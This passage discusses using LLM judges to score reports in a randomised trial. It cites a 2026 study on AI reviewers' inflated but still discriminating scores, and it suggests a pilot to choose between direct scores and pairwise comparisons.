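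Scores can also be too generous but still useful. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that AI reviewers overrated papers by about two to three points when they scored them directly, and by less than one point when they used comparative methods. Yet the direct scores separated accepted from rejected papers about as well as Elo ratings did. In a randomised trial, this bias would mostly cancel because it raises the scores of assisted and unassisted reports alike. Inconsistency is more of a problem, and the direct scores were unreliable when the researchers repeated them.

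An experimenter can use the pilot to choose between scores and comparisons by having judges both score and compare the same 50 reports. If two judges' scores agree closely, the trial should record scores and use a smaller set of comparisons to convert them into rating points. If they don't, it should rely on the comparisons.
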